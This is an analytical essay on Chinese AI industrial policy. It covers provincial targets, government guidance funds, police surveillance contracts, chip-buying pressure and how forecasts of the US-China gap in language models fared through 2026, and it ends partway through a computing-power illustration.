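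Provinces also used their own advantages. Guizhou, which is cool and has plenty of hydropower, attracted data centres from Tencent and Alibaba. Shenzhen has set aside up to 500 million yuan a year for developing and training AI models. In 2022 Wuhan helped Beijing towards its goals by letting Baidu run fully driverless taxis before China had a national law on who is liable when one hits someone. By 2024 Baidu had more than 400 of these taxis in the city.

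Ding had shown that the central agencies were no more united than the provinces. Zeng adds that the science ministry gained influence that scientists at the national academies lost, and that some critics expected the extra layer of bureaucracy to slow research.

### Adding up the targets

Zeng's best-known numbers come from the provinces' targets for the size of their "core" AI industry in 2020.

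| Government | Target (billion yuan) |
|---|---|
| Shanghai | 100 |
| Beijing, Guangdong, Sichuan and Zhejiang | 50 each |
| Anhui | 15 |
| Hunan | 10 |
| Liaoning, Jilin, Heilongjiang and Guangxi | 19 together |
| **Total for these 11** | **344** |
| **State Council's target for all of China** | **150** |

Together, eleven provinces promised 2.3 times the State Council's target for the whole country. Zeng notes that Hunan's deadline was 2021 and Zhejiang's was 2022. Without those two provinces, the total is 284 billion yuan, still almost twice the national target. For "related" industries, ten provinces promised 2 trillion yuan against a national target of 1 trillion.

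The industry was much smaller than these targets. One estimate put its core at 57 billion yuan in 2019, so it would have had to grow 2.6 times in a year to meet the national target and six times to meet the provincial ones. Estimates for 2020 ranged from 40 billion to 160 billion yuan, mostly because people disagreed about what to count. Another of Zeng's interviewees thought there was no need to make a fuss, because the value of the industry "is all up to how you calculate".

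These figures are good evidence of poor coordination. In Mao's planned economy, officials in Beijing would have given Sichuan a mandatory quota. Here, nobody seems to have divided the national target among the provinces or made them revise their numbers when the total was too high. Officials probably set some of the targets to impress their superiors.

But every province that overshot erred in the direction Beijing wanted, so the figures do not show that Beijing failed to steer the provinces. A leader who hoped to get local officials excited about AI might have been quite pleased. A list of targets also cannot show how much the provinces spent or whether their companies did good research. Zeng concludes that foreign analysts "vastly exaggerate" Beijing's capacity to coordinate Chinese money and organisations toward a single objective. His evidence supports that conclusion but leaves open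 how well Beijing can mobilise that money and those organisations.

Investors' behaviour is better evidence that Beijing had limited power to steer money. Funding for China's AI industry fell from 148 billion yuan in 2018 to 97 billion in 2019 as investors lost confidence, even though the State Council had made AI a national priority only two years earlier.

### How guidance funds work

Chinese governments use guidance funds to move money more reliably. These are investment funds meant to draw state and private money into favoured industries. According to Luong, Arnold and Murphy in *Chinese Government Guidance Funds*, a central or local agency usually creates a fund, announces how much it hopes to raise and puts in part of the money. Other investors supply the rest. The fund then buys shares in young companies, directly or through smaller funds, with the aim of selling them later at a profit.

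Wei, Ang and Jia found in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China* that a city putting money into a fund typically expected private investors to add two or three times as much, and required the fund to invest in the city or in industries the city had chosen. If a city put in 100 million yuan and all went well, local start-ups picked by experienced investors would receive up to 400 million yuan.

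Wei and colleagues report that the economist Barry Naughton saw these funds as a milestone and a qualitative shift in China's industrial policy, compared with the older practice of direct government investment. Beijing introduced them in 2005. According to *The Power of Innovation* (Kennedy 2026), the government turned from broad guidance of the economy to supporting particular industries around the same time. Naughton and Kennedy both describe a state trying harder to steer the economy, which is compatible with Zeng's doubts about how well it coordinated the results.

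The funds raised much less money than the enormous sums announced. The third row of the table comes from Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, a 2026 article based partly on interviews with Chinese investors.

| Date | Funds | Target (yuan) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 (CSET) | 1,741 | 11 trillion | 4.76 trillion raised, or 43% |
| End of 2021 (Wei and colleagues) | 1,849 | 10.18 trillion | 26% of funds had reached their target |
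| End of 2024 (Wang) | 2,023 | 10.39 trillion | 6.44 trillion committed, or 62% |

The improvement since 2020 may be smaller than it looks, because the latest figure includes money that investors had promised but not necessarily paid. Only about a quarter of the money the funds invested between 2000 and 2023 went to AI-related firms, so treating their 2020 target of about 1.55 trillion US dollars as China's AI budget would overstate that budget several times over.

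By the end of 2021, only 633 of the 1,849 funds had made an investment. Wei and colleagues interviewed fund executives in Beijing to find out why. The best venture capital firms could raise money elsewhere and disliked being told where to invest, which left the funds with weaker partners. Many provinces also had few start-ups worth backing. Almost every province set up a fund for medicine and biotechnology, for example, but only a few cities had strong companies in the field.

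Officials' career incentives made these problems worse. A local leader could win credit by announcing a large fund and then move to another post within a few years, and the successor would rather start a new fund than rescue an old one. Xi's anti-corruption campaign also hindered his AI goals by making officials afraid of losing state money, so they boasted about targets but held back on investments.

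The funds did not attract much private money either. Government auditors examined 235 of them in 2016 and found that only 15% of the capital was private. The state was mostly moving its own money around, although it may have moved some to better uses.

A few funds did much better. The national chip fund, often called the Big Fund, aimed for 120 billion yuan in its first round and raised almost 139 billion. It then raised 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. It had a narrow purpose and the backing of the finance ministry, whereas a typical local fund had to please a city government that wanted jobs and quick results.

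Beijing has since created two national funds whose investments include AI start-ups, one of 60 billion yuan in January 2025 and another of 100 billion less than a year later. The second passes its money to three regional funds, which pass it to smaller ones that private investors usually run. Wang thinks that at each step the people managing the money are less willing to wait for a return. National funds may nominally wait 15 or 20 years, but local officials change posts every three to five. More than 80% of Chinese venture deals also let investors demand their money back if the company misses a goal, such as listing on the stock market by a set date, and in about two-thirds of cases the founder is personally liable. Founders who risk their own assets are unlikely to spend five years on basic research, even if the national fund's managers would prefer it.

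### Companies that were AI in name only

Generous support also attracted fake AI companies. Zeng cites a 2018 report in which the consultancy Deloitte said that "90% or even 99%" of China's AI companies were fake and had used the AI label to get state subsidies. Wei Zhe, an investor, separately estimated that 90% of the AI products on the Chinese market were not really AI.

These figures sound more like exasperated guesses than counts. There was no agreed definition of AI, so people could disagree about whether a talking speaker was an AI product or a fraud. The figures also don't show how much public money the impostors received. But the underlying problem is plausible, because officials who handed out subsidies had to judge whether a company's software was what the company claimed, and Ding had found that the government was short of people with that sort of experience. Wang cites a count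 from 2026 in which some 80,000 Chinese AI companies dissolved or deregistered in about two years. Many were probably ordinary failures, but some presumably had little to do with AI.

### Police contracts and private software

The best evidence that the state helped AI companies comes from their work for the police. A company that analyses street-camera footage for a police department may gain access to a vast number of images of faces to train its software on. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, tested whether this access helped companies develop products for other customers.

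They identified 7,837 Chinese firms that worked on facial recognition and matched them with almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and with the firms' official software registrations. They then compared firms that had won police contracts with one another, because comparing them with firms that had not might only have shown that the police choose good firms. Of the winners, 387 got their first police contract in a prefecture (the level of government below a province) that had recently bought more surveillance cameras per person than the median, and 532 in one that had bought fewer. Both groups gained money and a prestigious customer, but the first group probably gained more data.

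Over the next three years, the firms with data-rich contracts released about 1.9 more commercial products than the others, an increase of 20% over their output before the contract. They also released 2.9 more products for government customers, an increase of 52%. The commercial figure has a wide margin of error, from roughly 0.8 to 2.9 products. The two groups' output had followed similar trends before the contracts, which makes it less likely that the police in camera-rich places had picked firms that were already growing faster.

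However, Beraja and colleagues inferred a firm's access to data from the number of cameras, and nobody observed firms receiving the data. The restrictions that Cheng and Lim described could have kept a firm from using the footage elsewhere, but Beraja and colleagues allow that a firm that had to leave the footage with the police might still have reused the algorithm it had trained there. The study also counts products without measuring their quality or sales, and the program that sorted them by type of customer was right only about 72% of the time.

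Even with these weaknesses, the study is strong evidence that Chinese state spending made private AI firms more productive. It is weaker evidence of steering, because the police were buying surveillance systems and may have had no interest in software for shops. A related study, *AI-tocracy*, by Beraja, Kao and colleagues, found that local governments bought more facial-recognition AI after local unrest. Officials worried about protests thus helped the industry considerably, even if they were not trying to carry out the AI plan.

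State investors seem to have helped as well. Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, found that government funds backed AI firms that looked weaker than those chosen by private funds, but that these firms then grew faster. Small firms often grow faster in percentage terms, so this does not prove that officials were better at picking them. But private investors seem to have taken government funding as a good sign. Among AI firms that received both kinds of money, 71% received the government's first, according to SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a Stanford summary of the same research. Nobody knows whether the results justified the cost, according to the summary.

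These results can be consistent with the poor record of the guidance funds, because the two studies used different samples. Wei and colleagues counted all the funds, including the many that never invested, whereas Beraja and colleagues studied companies that had received money. Even if most of the announced funds achieved nothing, the money that was spent could still have done some good.

### Starting a rush and stopping it

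Kennedy, a longtime scholar of Chinese industry at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, credits Beijing with spending on a scale no other government matches. An earlier study by his centre estimated that China spent almost $250 billion on industrial policy across all industries in 2019, or 1.73% of GDP, compared with $84 billion, or 0.39%, in the United States. Under a looser definition, the Chinese figure rises to about 4.9% of GDP, and the International Monetary Fund arrived at a similar range.

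He thinks the results vary too much between industries for anyone to call the system a success or a failure. China leads the world in electric cars but has made little progress in airliners. In 2015 the premier, Li Keqiang, complained that China had to import the tips of its ballpoint pens. Chinese producers received more than $20 million to fix this, and two years later a state-owned steelmaker announced that it had mastered the technique, but imports were still growing in 2023.

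Beijing had more success raising research spending, though it didn't fully control the level. China missed its target for research spending as a share of GDP in all four five-year plans from 2001 to 2020, each time by a quarter of a percentage point or less. But spending rose from 1.3% of GDP to 2.4% over those plans, and it has since reached 2.7%, above the latest target.

Kennedy finds several weaknesses, including that Beijing sets priorities in so many industries that they hardly count as priorities, that officials favour state-owned and local firms regardless of ability, and that weak companies take too long to close. He also thinks that Xi, by centralising decisions, has encouraged local officials to put on a show of compliance.

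Humanoid robots are a recent example of how quickly local governments and investors can respond to a signal from Beijing. In November 2023 the industry ministry published guidelines that called them a potentially disruptive technology. Wang reports that provinces and cities soon wrote their own plans and set up funds. Within two years China had more than 150 humanoid robot manufacturers. In the first nine months of 2025, start-ups in robotics and related fields raised about 50 billion yuan in 610 funding rounds.

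There was a similar rush to build language models, though ChatGPT did more to start it than any ministry. By mid-2023 China had at least 130 of them, many nearly identical. Robin Li of Baidu called this a significant waste of computing power, though Baidu stood to gain from having fewer rivals.

Officials have found it harder to slow investment and price competition. Xi has called for an end to "disorderly" price competition, and the economic planning commission has told local governments to avoid duplicating one another's investments. Wang sees no meaningful results so far. She reports that many people in the industry doubt Beijing will try very hard, because overcapacity also makes technology cheap. Competition among language-model companies cut the price of using their models by more than 90%.

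Wang thinks AI could develop as electric cars did. About 500 carmakers started, some 400 closed, and the survivors were efficient enough to compete abroad. If she is right, the strong companies that survive partly justify the slow closures Kennedy describes. A country can learn a lot from having a hundred carmakers, but the comparison may not hold for the most advanced AI, because a hundred laboratories sharing a limited supply of good chips may each have too few to train a leading model.

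### Which chips companies buy

Beijing has also tried to influence which chips those laboratories use. Many Chinese developers prefer chips from Nvidia, an American company, but the government wants them to rely on Chinese suppliers such as Huawei.

At first officials mainly used persuasion. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that they had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips. DeepSeek tried but ran into persistent technical problems, even with a team of Huawei engineers in its office. It went back to Nvidia's chips for training and used Huawei's to run the finished model. The following month, Reuters reported that Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies still wanted Nvidia's chips despite official pressure not to buy them.

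Officials had more success when they banned purchases. The Financial Times reported that in September 2025 the Cyberspace Administration told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, and that the companies told their suppliers to stop work. Reuters reported in November that the government had also barred foreign AI chips from new data centres that received state money. Companies could obey these bans even though Huawei's chips were not good enough for DeepSeek's training runs.

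By 2026 Chinese companies were moving more of their spending to domestic chips, as Li (2026) reported in *China's AI chip buyers turn from Nvidia to local suppliers*. Tencent was considering moving up to half of its Nvidia budget, according to Hindustan Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift AI chip spending to Chinese alternatives* (2026). AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), which relies on four people familiar with the matter, attributes the companies' latest changes to new American restrictions that threatened their supply, so Beijing's pressure was probably not the main reason.

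Kennedy had described the same pattern across Chinese industry. Many companies were "grudging partners" in the drive for self-reliance as long as they could buy better foreign technology. When the United States made that technology less reliable, their interests began to match the government's. Beijing's bans also gave companies a reason not to depend on Nvidia, so the effects of the two governments' actions are hard to separate completely. Still, Beijing had wanted this shift for years, and the companies moved fastest when Washington gave them a commercial reason to.

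### Has Beijing pooled its computing power?

If Beijing commanded its AI companies, it could put the country's best chips in one place and merge rival laboratories into a single project. No public evidence from 2025 or 2026 shows it doing either, which is consistent with Transformer's account of the country's computing power. In December 2026, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were still working out their own chip budgets, which they would hardly need to do if the state assigned the chips.

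The closest China has come to pooling computing power is "Eastern Data, Western Computing", a national scheme meant to send heavy computing work to western provinces, where power is cheap. It has brought little order. In 2023 and 2024 local governments and companies proposed more than 500 data-centre projects, many of them outside the west. Many centres have stood idle or run at 20% to 30% of capacity, and developers have scrapped more than 100 projects. In July 2025 Reuters reported that officials were planning a national network to sell the spare capacity. Such a network would help many customers find computing power, but it would not concentrate that power on one model.

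The laboratories are also still rivals. Wang names eight Chinese developers that were finding customers abroad in 2026, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. Officials have brokered a few mergers to reduce overcapacity in Chinese industry, but no merger of the leading AI laboratories is publicly known.

Beijing could become more forceful. The Party's October 2025 proposals for the next five-year plan call for "extraordinary measures" for breakthroughs in several industries, including aerospace and new materials. Beijing could also run a secret AI project, and a state laboratory with a few thousand chips might escape notice for a long time. A project large enough to overtake the leading American companies would be much harder to hide, because it would probably have to take chips and senior researchers from Alibaba, ByteDance or DeepSeek, whose customers and competitors would notice.

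## How far behind the United States was Chinese AI?

A government's control over its AI companies doesn't determine how good their products are, so analysts before 2024 also had to judge the quality of Chinese AI. Jeffrey Ding treated this as a separate question, and his list of myths included the idea that China was winning. He and other sceptics were right that China was behind in 2018 and in 2023. But the gap in language models has since shrunk from years to months, which several of them did not expect.

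### Ding's AI Potential Index

In his 2018 report, Ding tried to quantify the gap with his AI Potential Index, which estimates a country's share of the world's total AI capability on a scale from 0 to 100. He chose four drivers of AI progress: hardware, data, research and algorithms, and the commercial AI sector. He could not measure these directly, so he used proxies. For example, he used the number of mobile phone users to estimate how much data American companies would hold.

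He averaged the proxies within each driver and then averaged the four results, which gave every driver the same weight.

| Driver | Proxies, as % of world total (China v United States) | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor market, 2015 (4 v 50); funding for makers of FPGAs, a type of reprogrammable chip (7.6 v 42.4) | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | Mobile phone users, 2016 (20 v 5.5) | 20 | 5.5 |
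| Research and algorithms | AI experts (13.1 v 26.2); presentations at AAAI, a leading AI conference, 2015 (20.5 v 48.4) | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial AI sector | AI companies, 2017 (23 v 42); investment, 2012–2016 (6.6 v 43.4); start-up funding, 2017 (48 v 38) | 25.9 | 41.1 |
| **Index** | Average of the four drivers | **17** | **33** |

China's score was about half the American one, and China led only in data. Kai-Fu Lee and Paul Triolo had pointed out in 2017 that Chinese consumers made 50 times as many mobile payments as Americans. Some people in the industry thought data mattered most. Qi Lu, Baidu's chief operating officer, called it the "primary means of production" and expected it to outweigh China's weaknesses. If Lu was right, giving every factor equal weight understated China's position.

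Ding's numbers show how much more data would have to count. Suppose it counts *w* times as much as each of the other drivers. The other three add up to 48.5 for China and 124.6 for the United States, so the two countries tie when

48.5 + 20*w* = 124.6 + 5.5*w*

The answer is about 5.2, which Ding rounded down to "over four times". Lu would have had to believe that data was worth more than chips, researchers and companies combined in order to call it a tie. Helen Toner suggested to Ding that data might even become less important, because developers could, for example, train robots in simulations.

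Ding called the index a first attempt and warned that his proxies left out a lot. The number of phone users doesn't measure the quality of the data, and a count of experts gives a genius and an average engineer equal weight. The number of phone users also determines a quarter of each country's score. Without it, China would have scored 16 and the United States 42. The investment figures were uncertain too. Another estimate put China's share of the world's AI investment at 33% instead of 6.6%, but using it raises China's score only to 19 and leaves the American score at 33.

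The averaging is a bigger problem, because it lets strength in one driver make up for weakness in another. Having many phone users doesn't help a laboratory that can't get good chips to train its models on. Ding did recognise how weak China was in hardware. None of its top ten chipmakers specialised in graphics processors, the chips developers mostly use to train AI, and he thought catching up might take a long time, "if it happens at all".

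### The case that China was pulling ahead

Other analysts were more impressed by some of the same evidence. In 2020 Graham Allison again considered whether China was beating America to AI supremacy, this time with Eric Schmidt. They emphasised China's research spending, its leading start-ups and its valuable internet companies. The National Security Commission on AI, which Schmidt chaired, suggested in 2021 that China was poised to overtake the United States in making new advances, citing China's share of the most influential AI papers and of start-up investment. In a later essay, *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding summarised both arguments and thought they gave too much weight to invention.

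They had some basis, however. By 2014 China had passed the United States in AI patents and in articles on deep learning, the method behind most modern AI. Its start-ups also received more funding than American ones in 2017. Ding replied that AI moves too fast for journal articles to be a good measure, and that the United States was still well ahead in conference papers, which were also more heavily cited.

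The Oxford scholars Carl Frey and Michael Osborne were more dismissive of China than Ding was. In 2020 they compared the excitement about Chinese AI with earlier predictions that Japan would dominate computing. Japan had failed to make radical breakthroughs, and they thought China looked even less likely to overtake the United States than Japan had in the 1980s.

The belief that China was catching up fast persisted after an American company released ChatGPT. In May 2023 Sam Altman told the US Senate that regulation might slow American companies and let "China or somebody else" move faster. The same month Alexandr Wang, an AI entrepreneur, called the American position "relatively precarious". About a year later Arthur Herman, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, described China as moving ahead with its plans to become the world's AI superpower. He relied partly on a forecast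 that China's share of AI investment would rise from 4.6% in 2022 to 33% in 2027. All three were describing a trend, and China could have been improving quickly while still being far behind.

### Chinese language models in 2023

In April 2023, Ding and Xiao published *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, the first detailed study in English of China's large AI models. They examined 26 models from 2020 to 2022, most of which worked with text, images or both, and interviewed researchers at leading Chinese laboratories.

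Some analysts concluded that the best Chinese models were "not far behind" Western ones. Huawei and its partners had released PanGu-α less than a year after OpenAI announced GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT. PanGu-α had 207 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 had set a record on an English test of language understanding. The server company Inspur had trained its Yuan 1.0 model with slightly more computing power than OpenAI used for GPT-3.

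But Ding and Xiao also found that a model's size could be misleading. Huawei's PanGu-α was larger than GPT-3 but received only about a fifth of the computing power, because Huawei's team stopped training it early. Alibaba cut a planned training run from 120 days to 35. WuDao 2.0, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, became famous in 2021 for having ten times as many parameters as GPT-3, but it was a collection of separate models, and no paper clearly described the whole system.

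The science ministry and the Beijing city authorities sponsored the Beijing Academy, which Ding and Xiao thought was probably China's most ambitious project explicitly aimed at artificial general intelligence. It is the closest thing in their survey to the "AGI Manhattan Project" that Altman had described to American officials. However, it opened in November 2018, a year after his claim, and it brought universities and companies together rather than taking them over. It also had trouble managing large teams. In 2022 a reader found plagiarised passages throughout a 200-page review that the academy had published with nearly 100 authors. Journalists suspected that senior researchers had given students as little as a week to write a section.

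Two months after their survey, Xiao and Ding published a more pessimistic article in *Foreign Affairs* with Toner, who was by then at Georgetown's CSET. They wrote in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (2023) that China trailed its competitors in language models by "years, not months". Chinese researchers had told them the lag was at least two or three years. That same month, Ding estimated in *What We Get Wrong About AI & China* that Chinese laboratories had needed one and a half to two years to match GPT-3.

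These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. One was the time Chinese developers had already taken to match GPT-3, whereas the article compared Chinese models with the newest American ones. OpenAI had released ChatGPT just as the survey period ended, and GPT-4 in March 2023. To get from GPT-3 to ChatGPT, OpenAI had used people's ratings of a model's answers to train it to give better ones. Ding had seen no Chinese paper that applied this technique to a language model, though he said he might have missed one.

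Toner and colleagues gave several reasons why China might stay behind. Its laboratories mostly reproduced and adjusted foreign research, so they would probably slow if leading foreign laboratories did. They also depended on foreign chips. Of the models whose chips the three authors could identify, 17 used Nvidia's and only three used Chinese ones.

Censorship was another burden. Companies could not predict everything a chatbot would say and had only crude ways to keep it off a subject, so a very careful company would end up with a less useful product. One Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that the country's chatbots could not even count to ten, because eight and nine would suggest 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square massacre. The draft rules on generative AI threatened to increase the burden, but regulators softened them a month later. The weak economy and the regulatory crackdown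 had also led many start-ups to move abroad, where they could find foreign investors and customers.

The article conceded that Chinese AI might "yet turn a corner". It mainly warned Americans not to repeat the mistake of the Cold War, when officials based policy on a Soviet lead in bombers and missiles that did not exist.

### Ding's argument about slow diffusion

Ding (2023), in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, gave the US Senate a different reason to doubt China's strength. He thought China was much better at producing new breakthroughs (innovation) than at getting businesses throughout the economy to use them (diffusion). If so, China could have a chatbot as good as ChatGPT and still gain less from it than the United States.

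He expected diffusion to matter greatly for AI because AI is a general-purpose technology, one that can improve many industries, as electricity did. Factories and power plants had to change before electricity made economies much more productive. In the late 19th century the United States outgrew Britain and Germany mainly by spreading machine tools through almost all its industries, not by inventing the most. The Soviet Union had excellent scientists after the Second World War but was bad at putting their discoveries to use.

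The table shows Ding's main evidence. The first two rows come from the 2020 Global Innovation Index, a UN agency's ranking of countries. Ding split the index into measures of innovation and measures of diffusion.

| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Average world rank for innovation | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| Average world rank for diffusion | 47.2 | 26.9 |
| World rank for access to and use of digital technology (2017) | 83 | 16 |
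| Companies using cloud computing (2018) | Less than half the US rate | Over 85% |
| Universities with at least one researcher published at a leading AI conference (2020–2021) | 29 | 159 |

State control probably did hold China back in cloud computing, through which many companies will use AI. China's policies had slowed the spread of cloud services. Censorship and rules about keeping data in the country cut small businesses off from foreign providers, and state-owned enterprises worried about letting someone else store their data.

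Nearly all the figures predate ChatGPT and measure older technologies, which weakens the argument. China skipped credit cards and went straight to mobile payments, and chatbots may spread more like payment apps than like factory software. Ding thought they wouldn't, because businesses need skilled staff to adapt language models to their work. Some of the numbers are also uncertain. In June 2023 he recalled that about 100 Chinese universities and 400 American ones met the standard in the last row, far more than he told the Senate in September, though the United States was well ahead both times. He also cautioned that his argument applied to economic growth and had less to do with prestige or military power.

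The full argument appeared in a peer-reviewed paper, *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (Ding 2024). Ding later pointed out that the gap between inventing AI and using it was not unique to China. In a 2024 survey, only 7% of Americans said they used ChatGPT every day.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek began as an offshoot of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used AI to trade shares. Liang Wenfeng, who ran the fund, founded the company in 2023. In January 2025 it released R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem step by step before answering. DeepSeek trained R1 largely by rewarding correct answers to mathematics and programming problems.

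Singer and Sheehan judged that R1 placed Chinese models "squarely at the global frontier". OpenAI had previewed o1, the first well-known reasoning model, only four months earlier and had kept most of its method secret. DeepSeek was still following OpenAI's lead, but the gap was now months, and DeepSeek's researchers had to work out much of the method themselves. Gregory and Hammond recalled in the journal American Affairs that R1 surprised many Americans.

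DeepSeek surprised Beijing too, according to Singer and Sheehan. It had not been on the national team or among the state-sponsored laboratories that Ding and Xiao singled out in 2023.

DeepSeek's success fits Ding's view that commercial targets held back the laboratories of companies like Alibaba, because DeepSeek could rely on a hedge fund's profits and did not need to sell much. His explanation of why China lagged was therefore better than his colleagues' estimate of how far behind it was.

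DeepSeek also had good chips. High-Flyer had bought thousands from Nvidia before the United States restricted exports in October 2022. Singer and Sheehan thought the early restrictions had little effect in general, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the rules. By mid-2025, Singer and Sheehan suspected that a shortage of advanced chips was delaying DeepSeek's next major model.

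### The gap in late 2026

Other Chinese companies have since caught up with DeepSeek. *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S.* (Chan and Castillo, 2026), an Associated Press report from September, named Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai (Zhipu's name abroad) alongside DeepSeek. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, found that Chinese models performed 6% worse than American ones in June 2026, compared with 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year (ChinaTechNews, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). Zhipu's GLM-5.2 reached the top of a world ranking for agentic coding, in which a model writes software with little supervision. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the overall gap at about 3%. China Daily is a state newspaper and has an interest in good news, but its figure continues the trend in Bloomberg Intelligence's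 findings.

In late November, however, Ahmed (2026) reported on the American site Tom's Hardware that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind (*Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*).

A 3% gap in test scores can be consistent with a lag of nine months. Language models often score close to the maximum on a test, so even a large difference in ability can produce a small difference in scores. Test scores also leave out models that companies have not released. The lag in months is more useful for predicting who will develop a new ability first, but it is harder to measure, and Ahmed's figure was an upper limit.

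Either way, the best Chinese models are behind the best American ones by months, and Chinese companies lead on some tasks.

### How the forecasts turned out

| Claim | Made by | Record by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China would take a long time to catch up in AI hardware | Ding, 2018 | Held |
| China was about to overtake the United States | Allison and Schmidt, 2020; the National Security Commission on AI, 2021 | Has not happened, but China came much closer |
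| China would fall short as Japan had | Frey and Osborne, 2020 | China has not overtaken, but its challenge has grown |
| Chinese language models were years behind | Toner and colleagues, June 2023 | Plausible then, out of date by January 2025 |
| Chinese laboratories depended on foreign research | Toner and colleagues, June 2023 | Partly held |
| Censorship would be a serious obstacle | Toner and colleagues, June 2023 | Mostly failed for the quality of models |
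| The American lead should last | Ding, September 2023 | Held, but the lead is much smaller |
| China would be slow to put AI to use | Ding, September 2023 | Unsettled |

The claim that China was "years, not months" behind has held up worst, although it described 2023 and was not strictly a forecast. A country that is two years behind may catch up in less than two years, because it can copy what worked and skip what didn't. The article treated imitation mainly as a weakness, but it was also a fairly quick way to close the gap. DeepSeek reached the frontier only 19 months after the article was published. Before that, Ding had reported in his essay on implementation that some Chinese models were beating their strongest Western rivals on certain tests.

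The optimists about China were right that it would gain on the United States, but so far it has not taken the lead. Allison and Schmidt would have had a better case had they predicted that China would become a close second.

Judgments about diffusion, or how widely AI is adopted, are the hardest to check. Ding said in 2023 that Chinese companies could not make use of open-source development, which speeds up adoption, but Chinese developers have since become known for publishing their models. Singer and Sheehan describe hospitals, hotel groups and local officials using DeepSeek within months of R1's release. Some of these projects were probably for show, since state-owned enterprises and local governments wanted to impress Beijing. Sinica's *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?*, a later interview with Ding, asked whether open source might be closing China's diffusion deficit.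 Answering that would take recent figures on how many ordinary Chinese businesses use AI day to day and what they gain from it.

### Chips or state control?

Chinese AI fell behind GPT-3 in 2020 and 2021, before China had any rules on generative AI and before the United States restricted exports of advanced chips, so neither state control of chatbots nor the chip restrictions can explain how the lag began. Chinese laboratories had put less computing power into many of their models, and commercial targets left them less room to experiment.

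China's rules did delay its companies somewhat after that. MERICS, a German think tank, blamed the late start on heavy state requirements in *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble*. Baidu, for example, had to wait about five months to open Ernie to the public, though it could keep developing models in private.

Censorship may also have been less of a burden than Toner and her colleagues feared. Singer and Sheehan suggest that officials came to see chatbots as less dangerous than social media. A chatbot's forbidden remark about Taiwan reaches one user, whereas a viral post can reach millions.

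Chip supply better explains the gap that remains. Colin Kahl wrote in Foreign Affairs that American companies control roughly 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies around 10%. Computing power limits how large a model a company can train, how many experiments it can run and how many customers it can serve. Bloomberg Intelligence similarly said that American laboratories use plentiful Nvidia chips to get the best performance they can, while Chinese ones look for cheaper methods and may give up some performance.

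Ahmed blamed the lag in November on export controls, Chinese chips that were not yet mature, and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. None of these is a case of Beijing holding its own companies back. The crackdown on distillation suggests that Chinese companies still learn a good deal from American models, as Toner and her colleagues had said.

The evidence that a shortage of chips held Chinese AI back is inconclusive, because Chinese models were catching up during the same years that the United States tightened its restrictions. Perhaps they would have caught up completely with more chips, but nobody can test this. Beijing also made the shortage somewhat worse by discouraging companies from using Nvidia's chips.

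## How did beliefs about Beijing's control affect AI race strategy?

Most American strategies for an AI race did not depend on Beijing commanding its companies, even when their supporters talked as if it did. The military case for the October 2022 chip export controls held as long as some Chinese buyers would quietly pass chips on to the army. The argument that regulating American firms would give China the lead depended on Beijing leaving its own firms alone, which it plainly wasn't doing by 2021. The belief that Beijing commanded its companies had more effect on how close the race looked, and therefore on how cautious the United States thought it could be.

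### What each power would allow

If Beijing could command its AI companies, China would be a unitary actor, a country that behaves like one decision-maker with one goal. Beijing could put the chips and senior researchers of Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek into a single project. American planners would have to compare their best laboratory with all of China's resources, and American diplomats would negotiate with the people who were building the AI.

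If Beijing could make its laboratories stop training large models but couldn't run a crash programme, it would be a less frightening rival and a more useful partner. Even a pause would require officials to notice violations in time. In 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls in China. A Shenzhen court later sentenced him to three years in prison, but the girls had already been born. Training a leading AI model should be easier to spot than gene editing because it takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. But officials couldn't recall an open-weight model that people around the world had already downloaded.

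If the Ministry of State Security can demand a company's model weights, the army could benefit from a private breakthrough that no official had planned. The same power to compel companies could help a treaty work, because Beijing could make them open their records to inspectors.

If Beijing could influence Chinese AI companies but not control them, the race would be among Chinese and American companies, with DeepSeek competing against Alibaba as well as OpenAI. Beijing could encourage the Chinese companies with funding, but a treaty with Beijing would achieve little, because a Chinese company could ignore it.

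### An illustration with 100 units of computing power

Suppose, for illustration, that China has 100 units of computing power for AI. Colin Kahl roughly estimates that American companies have 70% of the world total and Chinese companies have 10%, so the United States would have 700 units. Suppose also that five American firms split those units equally, with 140 each.

Total computing power is a reasonable starting point for comparing the two countries. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, the analyst Chris McGuire called it the key factor, since a developer can make up for weaker chips, to a point, by using more of them. If every project doubles its computing power once a year and nothing else matters, the larger project's lead in years is the number of doublings between the two, or log₂(larger ÷ smaller).

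| Case | Largest Chinese project | Largest American project | Ratio | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing commands one project; American firms compete | 100 | 140 | 1.4 | 6 months |
| Five rival firms on each side | 20 | 140 | 7 | 2.8 years |
| Both governments run one project | 100 | 700 | 7 | 2.8 years |

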